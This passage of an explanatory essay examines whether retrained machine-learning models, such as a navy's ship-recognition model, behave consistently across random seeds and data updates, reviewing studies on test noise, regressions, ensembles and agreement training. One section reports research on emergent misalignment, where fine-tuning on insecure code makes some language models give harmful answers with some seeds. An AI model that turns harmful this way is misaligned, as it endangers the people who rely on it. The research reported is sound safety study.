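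Radar research provides some indirect evidence. Synthetic aperture radar builds images from radar echoes. Much of the public research on recognizing military vehicles in these images uses MSTAR, a collection that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA assembled in the 1990s. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that the standard training and test images show the same vehicles in the same places. A model could therefore pass the test by recognizing the patch of ground behind a tank, much as a model might recognize a warship by its wake. Nobody has measured whether all seeds produce models that rely on the ground, or whether some produce models that rely on the tank instead.

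Camus and colleagues studied models trained entirely on simulated radar images, which a military might need if it has no images of a foreign vehicle. Their simulator, which their company had developed for the French defense ministry, used generic computer models of vehicles that differed from the real ones in details such as the position of a turret or a fuel barrel. They first tested other researchers' methods, training each one 50 times and averaging the results because training is random. The best method identified 54% of the real vehicles, compared with 77% in earlier work where the simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones. The method that did best in the earlier work fell from 91% to 31%. Camus and colleagues then raised the best result from 54% to 75% by adding heavy random changes to the simulated training images.

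Training with the earlier methods had appeared to go well, and Camus and colleagues stress that nothing observable during training would have revealed the poor results, so anyone who inspects only the process could miss them. But the published comparison gives only averages, which show a loss common to the models but not how much the 50 models behind each average differed. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) come somewhat closer in *Soft Segmented Randomization*. They trained each network ten times on simulated images, tested it on real ones and reported the standard deviation as well as the average. But their aim was to raise accuracy on real images, not to compare how models that were equally good on familiar data differed on unfamiliar data.

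Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing data. Radar specialists already test under "extended operating conditions", and *Semi-Supervised SAR ATR Framework with Transductive Auxiliary Segmentation* (2023) uses three of these, changing the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or its version. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) adds unfamiliar sensors and electronic jamming to the changes a system should withstand. For sonar, *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026) introduces a benchmark with seven types of underwater signal and four kinds of shift, including one from simulated signals to sea-trial recordings. Researchers would need to train perhaps fifty models on one of these collections and publish every score.

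Until then, there are good reasons to expect some variation. Military researchers use the same kinds of network as civilian ones and train them in the same way. Camus and colleagues, for example, used ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as the classifier in the Google experiment. Labeled military data are also scarce, which tends to leave more models that fit equally well. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) reports that annotated recordings are in short supply and that the signals are highly sensitive to the environment and the recording equipment. The Google researchers also found variation in tasks as different as analyzing eye photographs and calculating genetic risk scores.

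The size of the variation is much harder to generalize to military models than its existence. A radar model that distinguishes ten vehicles has a narrower task than a classifier with 1,000 classes, and its developers know the physics of the sensor. The Google team chose stress tests on which researchers already expected problems, and even BERT was consistent in most of the HANS categories. A navy has reason to suspect that some important behavior of its ship model changes from one retraining to the next, but until it measures the spread in haze, it has no basis for assuming 2.4 points or 17.

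The experiments also held the data fixed, whereas a navy's monthly update adds new photographs. Let S be a retrained model's score on a fixed stress test, and let T be the training data for that month. If T varies from month to month, the variance of S is

Var(S) = E[Var(S | T)] + Var(E[S | T]).

The first term is the average variance from random choices when the data are fixed, which the seed experiments measure. The second term is the variance from changes in the data, and it cannot be negative. So over the same range of datasets, monthly updates vary at least as much as reruns do on average, and an authority that measured only reruns would tend to underestimate the total variance.

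But the spread may be smaller in later months than it was on January's data. If February's update includes 500 photographs of warships at anchor, a model that relies on wakes will do badly on the training data itself, and most runs may learn to rely on the shape of the hull instead. New data can also create a shortcut, for example if every photograph of a new class of frigate comes from the same camera. The authority would have to repeat the measurement at least whenever the data change in a way that might matter.

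A navy could also continue training from last month's weights instead of starting again, hoping the new model would stay close to the old one. It is an open question whether this would work for military models. The 100 BERT models all started from the same trained weights, apart from one small layer, yet only some learned to use word order.

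## Whether larger models and more data remove the differences

Most of the models in these experiments were smaller than those developers would use now, and many were trained on less data. If models trained on enough examples all give the same answers, the differences between retrainings should shrink as models and datasets grow. A navy could then test one ship model and expect its replacements to behave like it. Some of the differences may also have been smaller than they looked, because any test set is only a sample.

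### How much of the variation is test noise

Keller Jordan argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that much of the variation between repeated runs comes from the limited size of the test set. Suppose every newly trained ship-recognition model has a 10% chance of mislabeling each of 400 test photographs, with independent errors across photographs. The standard deviation of scores between runs would then be √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Yet every one of these models would be 90% accurate over an unlimited supply of photographs, so a team that retrained fifty times and kept the top scorer would not get a more accurate model.

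Jordan trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 to find out whether real models behave like this. The models averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of the models that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their high scores were almost entirely luck.

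The models' errors were also independent on individual images. About 36.2% of the models recognized one difficult image, and 60.7% recognized another. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the models (0.362 × 0.607) should have recognized both, and 21.83% did.

Jordan uses this to separate noise from real differences. Let n be the number of test images and εᵢ the share of runs that mislabel image i. Independent errors alone produce a variance in the test score of

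(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Subtracting this from the observed variance gives an estimate, apart from a tiny correction, of how much the models' true accuracy varies. For CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and noise alone would produce 0.145. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points.

This evidence supports a certificate that requires only average accuracy on familiar images. But it doesn't rule out regressions, since in one of Jordan's comparisons, pairs of fully trained models still disagreed on about 5% of the test images.

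The differences between his models are also larger on unfamiliar images. He trained a larger classifier 1,000 times on ImageNet and applied the same correction to several test sets. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet's own test images, 0.071 on a newer set meant to match them, 0.179 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, and 0.257 on a set of sketches. Because the correction removes the noise, these are real differences between models, and they are more than seven times as large on sketches as on ImageNet's own images.

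The differences are still small. In a typical group of 50 models, the best and worst would differ by a little over one point on sketches, much less than the 2020 study found on heavily pixelated photographs. A navy could tolerate a gap that small, but as in the 2020 study, a model that did well on one unfamiliar set did not necessarily do well on another. Scores were noticeably correlated only between the two sets with many sketches.

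Jordan found large real differences on familiar data in two situations. When training stopped too early, after four passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 64, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. He also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and estimated a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Earlier researchers had traced this instability to the training recipe and suggested raising the step size gradually and training for longer. A larger model can therefore vary more than a smaller one if the recipe doesn't suit it.

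### Language models that grow alike again

There is better evidence that size helps when developers train language models from scratch. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can compare two models by their probabilities as well as their final answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the difference between two models p and p′ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

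KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/p′(s)],

where the sum runs over every possible next word s. Suppose that after "the drone photographed a", one model gives "ship" and "boat" a probability of 50% each, while another gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence of the second from the first is 0.51. If the two models gave the same probabilities, it would be zero.

Fehlauer and colleagues compared models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights), throughout training. The five models of each size differed only in their random seeds. At first, every model gave all words nearly equal probabilities. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models learned how common each word is, which made them much more alike. From then until about step 2,000, they began to use the surrounding words, each in its own way, and their predictions moved sharply apart. After that, the predictions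 slowly became more alike again.

Runs of the larger models became similar again faster. Runs of the smallest hardly did so at all, and finished training about as far apart as they had started. The loss kept falling at every size, even while the runs were growing less alike, so an inspector who saw only the loss could not tell whether different runs were approaching the same model.

After diverging, even the larger models came to agree well only on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the". They agreed less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they disagreed more than they had before training began. If the ship model behaves similarly, successive versions may agree closely on fishing boats, which appear in thousands of photographs, and much less on a class of frigate that appears in twenty.

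Fehlauer and colleagues tested the models on held-out text from the same collection as the training data, so their main result applies to text similar to what the models were trained on. Their largest model is also less than a thousandth the size of today's largest open models.

### A speech model trained six times

A navy is more likely to adapt a large pretrained model to its own data than to train one from scratch. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with 2 billion parameters. They froze most of the model and trained about 53 million weights, which started at the same pretrained values in every run. The seed could therefore affect only the order of the recordings and dropout's random choices, although the researchers did not control rounding on the graphics processor. They expected the results to vary less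 between runs than if they had trained from scratch.

They trained the model with six seeds on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They tested the six resulting models on other LibriSpeech readings and on Common Voice, which volunteers recorded in a wide range of accents. They measured word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on LibriSpeech, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice.

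Of the six models, the one with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. This would happen one time in six if the two results were unrelated, so it does not show that doing well on familiar speech predicts doing badly on unfamiliar speech. But a developer who followed the usual practice of choosing the top scorer on LibriSpeech would have released the model that did worst on Common Voice.

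Scores tend to spread out more on hard tests, even familiar ones. Ginjala and colleagues checked this by dividing each test's standard deviation by its average error rate, which gave 1.1% on clear LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on more difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains part of the increase in spread, but the change to unfamiliar speech explains most of it.

The researchers also tested the noise explanation directly. They mainly wanted to know whether the model serves some groups of speakers worse than others, so they calculated the ratio of the error rates for the worst-served and best-served accent groups. Their first set of labeled accents had 2,333 recordings, with only 51 from one group. They then built a larger set of 8,998 recordings, with 1,500 from each group. To estimate sampling error, they repeatedly drew recordings at random from each set and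 recalculated the ratio.

With the larger set of test recordings, the interval from sampling error became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. The spread between seeds should have shrunk much more if it had come from sampling error, so the models really were different.

This ratio closely tracks the overall error rate, so most of its spread reflects some models being worse at unfamiliar speech in general. That weakens it as a measure of fairness, but an authority deciding whether to accept an untested model would care about this difference between models. On a second collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the sampling interval a researcher would normally report for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

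Ginjala and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds on an 8-billion-parameter version of the model. The scores had a range of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. The smaller model's range on Common Voice was 8.57, but part of that difference comes from its having six runs instead of three. Three draws from a bell curve span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, and six span about 2.5. Adjusting for this, the standard deviation on Common Voice was roughly 1.6 points for the larger model and 3.4 for the smaller one. The larger size may have reduced the differences, but three runs are too few to be confident of that, and the larger models still differed far more on unfamiliar speech than on familiar speech.

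### More data and more passes

More data had mixed effects. When Ginjala and colleagues added 500 hours of more varied recordings, for a total of 960 hours, the seed became much less important relative to one design choice, how heavily the model compresses the audio. At 460 hours, changing the seed moved the results more than changing the compression on 23 of 30 measures of unequal accuracy, and at 960 hours on only 6. That drop could also mean that compression had started to matter more. But on one measure, the number of runs needed to detect a given difference between two designs fell from five to one, so the spread between seeds did shrink on that measure.

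The seed's effect did not disappear with more data. For accents on Common Voice, the seed still accounted for about 71% of the variation at 960 hours. With more of the same clear audiobook speech, the spread was 37% larger at 460 hours than at 100. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, although a separate six-run experiment that varied the mix of recordings but not their number was inconclusive. A navy would likewise have more reason to expect more consistent behavior in haze from adding 1,000 hazy photographs than from adding 10,000 summer ones.

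More passes over the same recordings did not reduce the differences either. Going from one pass to three increased the spread across four seeds by 20% on the main measure of unequal accuracy and by 68% on the accent measure, while the error rate on familiar speech stayed the same. Longer training made true accuracy much more consistent in Jordan's experiments, but he measured that effect on familiar images.

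### Fine-tuned language models

In general-purpose language models, the choice of pretrained model seems to affect some behavior more than the seed does. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which a number in a question pulls the answer toward it. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, of 7 billion and 11 billion parameters, with three seeds each. On average, the biases varied only slightly more between seeds than scores on a standard knowledge test did. But some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

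Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the fine-tuning data between the two models. The resulting models resembled models built on the same pretrained model more than models fine-tuned on the same data. If a navy keeps using the same pretrained model from its supplier, part of the model's behavior should therefore stay stable from one fine-tuning to the next. But the two pretrained models differed in design and data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a supplier merely repeats its own training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that in families of BERT models, a new pretraining seed changes predictions less than a new fine-tuning seed does.

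A Greek company found much larger differences when it taught models to reason in Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model that uses about 4 billion of its about 36 billion parameters for each word. They ran one configuration with three seeds, and the average scores on Greek questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

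The weak model did much worse on logic questions, scoring 35.6 where the others scored 54.0 and 56.2. It also failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. Other behavior hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. The language measure was at its maximum and had little room to vary, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos rightly treat the similar lengths as stronger evidence of stability. All three models would have passed an acceptance test that checked only the language of their reasoning.

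### Unsafe behavior with some seeds and not others

An armed force would worry most about differences in whether a model behaves safely. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably this happens in 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters.

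Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each model with two seeds on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if insecure code lowered its score significantly more than secure code did.

Two models became misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and the rest with neither. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, the difference was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. A safety test of the model trained with the first seed would probably have missed a problem that was clear with the second. Both differences were in the harmful direction, though, so the contrast is less sharp than a count of passes and failures suggests.

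The two consistently misaligned models had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Greater size seems to have made the outcome more predictable by making the bad behavior appear every time, which at least makes it easier for an authority to catch. But size alone did not ensure consistency, since another version of the 671-billion-parameter model was significantly misaligned with only one seed.

Stopping the training early usually prevented the problem, and on average the models had by then learned 93% of the coding task. But the right moment to stop also depended on the seed. In one run, the 235-billion-parameter model was still safe at step 24 of 40, while in the other the last safe version was from step 12. A certified recipe that always stopped at step 24 would have produced an unsafe model in the second run. Developers would have to test intermediate versions of every run to know when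 to stop, which is a form of model-level testing.

Other safety results varied less. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, which is much closer to the harmful answers they were testing for, all 12 models became misaligned. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case across five seeds, and only the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most variable case, final harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model trained to refuse certain requests. Across two seeds, its rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, although the rate at which it wrongly refused harmless requests differed by up to 8 points.

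Researchers disagree about how much emergent misalignment depends on arbitrary details of training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that changing the schedule of training steps did not produce a better-aligned model that learned the narrow task equally well. This is evidence against the idea that a lucky training run could easily avoid the problem. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the behavior highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If so, the data a navy adds each month could change a model's safety more than a new random seed does.

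### When the variation shrinks

Variation tends to shrink when the training data make clear what the model should do. Common words appear so often that larger language models learn nearly the same probabilities for them. The Greek training examples repeatedly showed the model reasoning in Greek, and the trained model did so with every seed. This also explains why true accuracy on familiar images hardly varies once training is complete.

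The variation persists when the training data don't determine the correct transcription. Audiobook readings contain little information about how to transcribe many of the accents in Common Voice, so models that handle the readings equally well can handle the accents very differently. A larger model can extract more from the same recordings, but it can't recover information they don't contain. More varied data can supply some of that information, which would explain why the additional 500 hours helped and repeated passes did not.

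This account has exceptions. The larger BERT model varied widely on familiar data because its training was unstable. The largest models in the misalignment study became harmful with both seeds, although the insecure code contained no instructions to do so. Greater size can apparently make different runs generalize in the same unwarranted way.

A navy could reasonably expect a larger ship model and more training photographs to make its monthly versions more alike in conditions that the photographs cover well, such as fishing boats in clear weather. It has much less reason to expect this in conditions that they barely cover, such as an enemy vessel with new camouflage, since no one can photograph the camouflage before the enemy uses it.

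### How few runs researchers could afford

Training large models is expensive, so researchers have repeated it many times only for small models. The last column of the table shows how far the true standard deviation between runs could plausibly be from the measured one, at 95% confidence and assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Study | Model | Runs per setup | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
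|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, ImageNet | about 12 million parameters | 1,000 | 0.96 to 1.05 |
| Ginjala and colleagues | 2 billion | 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | up to 410 million | 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| Ginjala and colleagues | 8 billion | 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| Itzhak and colleagues | 7 and 11 billion | 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 36 billion | 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | up to 671 billion | 2 | 0.4 to 32 |

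Three runs can show that a large difference is possible, but not how often it occurs. In the Greek experiment, one run in three went badly, but the true rate could be one in ten or one in two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to confirm their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one, but they could not afford either. A study with only two runs has an 81% chance of missing a failure that affects one model in ten.

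## Whether a pipeline can be made to return the same behavior each time

Larger models and more data do not remove all the differences between retrained models, but engineers can also change how the pipeline trains models or which ones it releases. Making the March ship model behave like the February one doesn't necessarily make either behave well.

### Repeating the computation exactly

If every random choice and every rounding error repeats, the pipeline returns the same weights each time. Besides fixing the random seed, engineers must switch the graphics processor to routines that always add numbers in the same order. Summers and Dinneen estimate that this reduces speed by about 15%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) made training repeatable to the last bit for most of their language models, partly to cope with interrupted runs.

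Exact repetition lets an inspector run a contractor's code on the stated data and check that the resulting file matches the one the contractor delivered. But if the chosen seed produces a model that recognizes warships by their wakes, every rerun will produce the same model.

Fixing some of the random choices in training but not others barely reduces the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times each with different starting weights, different data orders and both. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 with only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 with only the order varied and 0.0082 with both. If the two sources contributed independently, the combined figure would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105, but either source alone produced nearly all of the spread. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but Summers and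 Dinneen found the same pattern with 100 runs of each kind.

Reusing a seed does not guarantee an exact repeat either. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a short text that helps a second model choose reliable sources when it answers questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, three runs with different data seeds scored 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390. A repeat of the first run with the same seed and training file scored 0.5333. Rounding could explain the difference, but so could the sampling of candidate texts and the division of work among processors, which also differed between the two runs.

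The repeat's score was much closer to the original than the scores from other seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.0054. But a single repeat is weak evidence that fixing the seed reduced the variation, because two scores would fall within 0.0010 of each other about one time in ten even if repeats varied as much as runs with new seeds.

The monthly update causes a more basic problem because adding 4,000 photographs changes the batches, so the weights differ from those of the earlier run almost from the first step. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight by one bit produced nearly the full variation, so there is little reason to expect a shared seed to keep the February and March models alike.

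Very simple models are an exception. Summers and Dinneen also tested linear classifiers, which score each label with a weighted sum of the pixel values. The loss of such a model has no separate low points where training could end up, and the one-bit change altered none of its predictions on the test images. The variation returned when they added one hidden layer, an intermediate stage of computation. A navy that used a linear model to recognize ships would lose a lot of accuracy.

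### Counting what an update breaks

A navy that adds new photographs wants the model to change. Ideally, the new model would keep every correct label and fix some of the wrong ones.

Suppose the old ship model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one 910, but the new model mislabels 40 images that the old one got right. The new model must also have corrected 50 of the old model's 100 errors, for a net gain of ten images. The same two accuracy scores are consistent with any number of regressions from 0 to 90, because all 90 of the new model's errors could be on images that the old one got right.

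Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such regressions negative flips and divide their number by the number of test images, which gives 4% here. They also compare the result with what would happen if the two models' errors were independent. The new model is wrong on 9% of all images, so it would then get about 81 of the old model's 900 correct images wrong, about twice the actual 40.

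When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on the same ImageNet photographs, the two models had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. But replacing one with the other caused regressions, meaning images that the first model classified correctly and the second did not, on 6.44% of the 50,000 test images, or more than 3,000. The problem persisted in more accurate networks. Two copies of the much deeper ResNet-152, each 78.3% accurate, differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a regression rate of about 5.2% if regressions and improvements were equally common.

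An update can also make a model easier to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which the new model loses resistance to manipulated inputs that the old one had. For example, the February and March ship models might both label an ordinary photograph of a frigate correctly, but only the March model mislabels the ship when a certain pattern is painted on it. Testers would miss this regression if they tested only ordinary images.

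### Starting from last month's weights

With a warm start, the team begins training from the approved February weights instead of random ones. The new model starts out behaving exactly like the old one but may drift from it as training continues. Smaller or fewer training steps limit the drift, but also how much the model can learn from the new photographs.

Summers and Dinneen's work suggests that models with a shared start soon diverge once their training differs. They trained classifiers identically for part of a 500-pass run, then let the random choices differ. When the runs split after 50 passes, the final models' accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the beginning. The variation fell only gradually as they moved the split later. At 50 passes the training steps were still close to their largest size, so a warm start with small steps should produce less variation.

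Yan and colleagues tested a warm start by giving the new model the old one's weights before training it on an enlarged dataset, but the update still caused regressions. In another experiment, they fine-tuned two models from the same ImageNet weights to identify plant and animal species. Replacing one with the other caused regressions on 7.77% of the test images. So a shared starting point is not enough, and training must also include something that preserves the old model's correct answers.

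### Training the new model to agree with the old one

Agreement training supplies that reason. For each training image, Yan and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

(α + βc) × ½ Σ (zₖ − oₖ)².

Here zₖ and oₖ are the scores that the new and old models give to label k, and c is 1 if the old model labeled the image correctly and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets how strongly the new model must match the old one on every image, and β adds weight to images the old model got right.

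With α at 1 and β at 5, regressions between the two ResNet-18 models fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. With β at 0, which matches the old scores equally on all images, regressions were 3.90%. But with β at 20, regressions rose to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55%.

Those models shared the same training data. Yan and colleagues also imitated real updates by training the old model on half the photographs and the new one on all of them. Agreement training reduced regressions from 3.98% to 2.85%. It helped even less when the old model was trained to recognize only 500 kinds of object and the new one 1,000. On photographs of the original 500 kinds, regressions fell from 8.05% to 7.37%.

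The old model is no useful guide to labels it has never learned, and each new label adds a possible wrong answer for familiar images. Even with agreement training, if the navy adds a class for a new frigate, the March model may give that label to some older warships that the February model labeled correctly.

### Averaging several models

Another approach is to train an ensemble, a group of models with different seeds, and average the scores they give each label so that their chance differences partly cancel.

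Suppose that for one photograph of a warship, the score for "warship" minus the score for "ferry" averages 1 over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 1. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of single models will call the ship a ferry. Averaging the scores of 16 independently trained models reduces the standard deviation to 1/√16, or 0.25. The average difference of 1 is then four standard deviations above zero, so only about 3 in 100,000 such ensembles will make that mistake.

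In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two single classifiers disagreed on 10.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, two five-model ensembles on 4.1%, and two twenty-model ensembles on 2.0%. Yan and colleagues measured regressions of 1.70% between ensembles of sixteen ResNet-18 models, and the error rate fell to about 26%. But the drone would have to run all sixteen networks on every image, and its computer may not be powerful enough.

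There are two ways to reduce this computation. Summers and Dinneen saved five versions of a model during a single training run, raising and lowering the step size between saves so that the versions would differ. Averaging the versions' outputs reduced disagreement to 6.1% without extra training, but the drone still has to run five networks.

*ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) instead trains eight models, then a ninth that imitates their average scores, and deploys only the ninth. When a ResNet-50 replaced the smaller ResNet-18, this method lowered regressions from 4.30% to 2.11% and the new model's error rate from 24.66% to 23.10%. For two language models fine-tuned to sort news articles, regressions fell from 0.93% to 0.29%. Developers have to train nine models for each release, and the old model should come from the same procedure.

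Ensembles remove only the part of the difference between the old and new pipelines that comes from chance. Zhao and colleagues describe an image's scores across training runs by their mean, μ, and their spread (covariance), Σ. If the two pipelines have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the difference between an ensemble of m models from each has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and covariance (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/m. Increasing m shrinks the covariance toward zero but leaves the mean unchanged. If February's photographs move the average difference between the "warship" and "ferry" scores from 1 to −1, a large ensemble will make the new mistake almost every time.

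The same reasoning applies to underspecification. If most of a pipeline's models rely on wakes and a few rely on hulls, their average will probably rely on wakes too. The navy's models would then behave consistently in the harbor, but they would consistently miss anchored warships.

A team can also average the networks' weights to get a single network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This fails for models trained separately from scratch, because two networks can do the same job with their parts in a different order. The first unit might respond to hulls and the second to wakes in one network, with these roles reversed in the other. After averaging, both units respond to a mixture of the two. Kim and colleagues found that averaging the weights of language models trained from scratch gave nearly random performance on standard benchmarks. When they continued training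 from an existing model, averaging the resulting weights worked slightly better than averaging the outputs. A navy that wants to average weights therefore also needs a warm start.

### Varied data and built-in invariances

Another option for an underspecified pipeline is to add the missing information to its training data. Adding photographs of warships at anchor, which leave no wake, makes wakes a less reliable cue. Adding artificially hazy copies of clear photographs teaches the model that haze doesn't change the label. In the speech experiments, more varied recordings reduced the effect of the random seed on some measures.

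Summers and Dinneen's classifiers disagreed with one another even though they were trained on randomly cropped and mirrored photographs, so random variation in the training images does not by itself ensure agreement.

For some changes, engineers can build the desired behavior into the system instead of hoping that the model learns it. Let f(x) be the scores for an image x, and let x′ be its mirror image. The system can report

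g(x) = ½[f(x) + f(x′)].

Mirroring an image twice restores the original, so g(x′) = g(x). Every model the pipeline can return will therefore give a ship and its mirror image the same label. Strong certification needs universal claims like this one, which can be established without testing the weights.

But the claim is also narrow, since two models can each give the same answer for an image and its mirrored copy and still disagree with each other about what the ship is. When Summers and Dinneen averaged scores over mirrored copies, disagreement fell from 10.7% to 8.2%. Adding shifted copies reduced it to 6.9%, and combining both with the five saved versions reduced it to 4.6%. On ImageNet, single models disagreed on 20.7% of the images, and models using the full combination still disagreed on 13.1%.

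Consistent behavior in haze is harder to build in because no exact operation removes haze. A team can train the model on several kinds of artificial haze, but it then has to measure how well the model handles real haze.

### Choosing a model by stress test

A team can also accept that training runs differ, train several candidate models, test each on hazy images or in a harbor, and release the best. If a share p of the pipeline's models passes the stress test, at least one of k candidates will pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When 70% of models work in harbors, three candidates give a 97% chance that at least one will. When only 10% do, the team needs 22 candidates for a 90% chance.

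A team that tested all 100 BERT models on sentences with the subject and object swapped could have released the one that scored 66%, but on passive sentences even the best model scored only 4%. Testing many models and choosing the best therefore yields a good model only if the pipeline produces one.

Some teams already choose seeds by ordinary test scores. *An algorithmic framework for the optimization of deep neural networks architectures* (2023) reports on forecasting models trained with 80 seeds. On one dataset, the worst seeds produced errors twice as large as the best result, and on another, up to five times as large. The researchers therefore had their software optimize the seed along with the other settings, and none of the 80 seeds beat the one it found. But a seed that does well on January's data has no known advantage on February's, so a navy would have to repeat the search every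 month.

The team also needs to check the winner's score on new images. Suppose the ship models' true accuracies in haze average 90%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the team tests each model on 500 images of warships in haze. The random choice of images adds an error to each score, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The best of twenty candidates will typically score about 3.1 points above average, but only about 1.1 points of that lead will come from higher true accuracy.

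### Old errors and untested conditions

Agreement training can also preserve the old model's errors, because the penalty pulls the new model toward the old one's scores even on images the old model mislabeled. Yan and colleagues tried limiting the penalty to images the old model had labeled correctly, but regressions fell only from 6.44% to 5.25%.

The table shows how several remedies affected regressions and the new model's total error rate on ImageNet. In the rows with more images, the old model was trained on half of each class's photographs and the new one on all of them.

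| Update and remedy | Regressions, without and with the remedy | New model's errors, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, agreement training (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44%, 2.35% | 30.29%, 30.47% |
| Same data, 16-model ensembles (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44%, 1.70% | 30.29%, 25.98% |
| More images, agreement training (Yan and colleagues) | 3.98%, 2.85% | 23.65%, 24.77% |
| More images and a larger network, agreement training (Zhao and colleagues) | 3.52%, 2.65% | 24.66%, 33.06% |
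| More images and a larger network, imitating an ensemble (Zhao and colleagues) | 3.52%, 2.21% | 24.66%, 23.10% |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with more images and a larger network, agreement training prevented about nine regressions but added 84 errors overall per 1,000 images. The old model had an error rate of 34.26%, so the new one lost almost all the benefit of the extra images and larger network. In Yan and colleagues' test with more images, agreement training prevented 11 regressions and added only about 11 errors, probably because their old model was better, with an error rate of about 28%. Agreement training would therefore add the most errors when the old model is already failing, which is often why a navy wants to retrain.

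Imitating an ensemble avoids this drawback because the new model never copies the old one. But a particular correct answer can then be lost if the new data change what most training runs learn.

Agreement training also penalizes differences between the old and new models' scores only on training images, and these experiments counted regressions on test images from the same source. If the training images include hardly any warships at anchor, two models can have closely matching scores on every training image and still score anchored warships differently.

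Selection by stress test has a similar limit. Suppose the scores on two tests follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ across models. Models that score s standard deviations above average on the first test will score, on average, ρs standard deviations above average on the second. The best of twenty candidates on a haze test typically scores about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If ρ is 0.2, its expected score on a harbor test is only about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and if ρ is zero, choosing it for haze doesn't raise the expected harbor score at all. A low ρ is plausible, given D'Amour and colleagues' results on different kinds of image damage. The navy can add a harbor test and choose the candidate that does best on both, but it has no test for camouflage that the enemy hasn't used yet.

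## How many retrainings and which acceptance tests would support a guarantee

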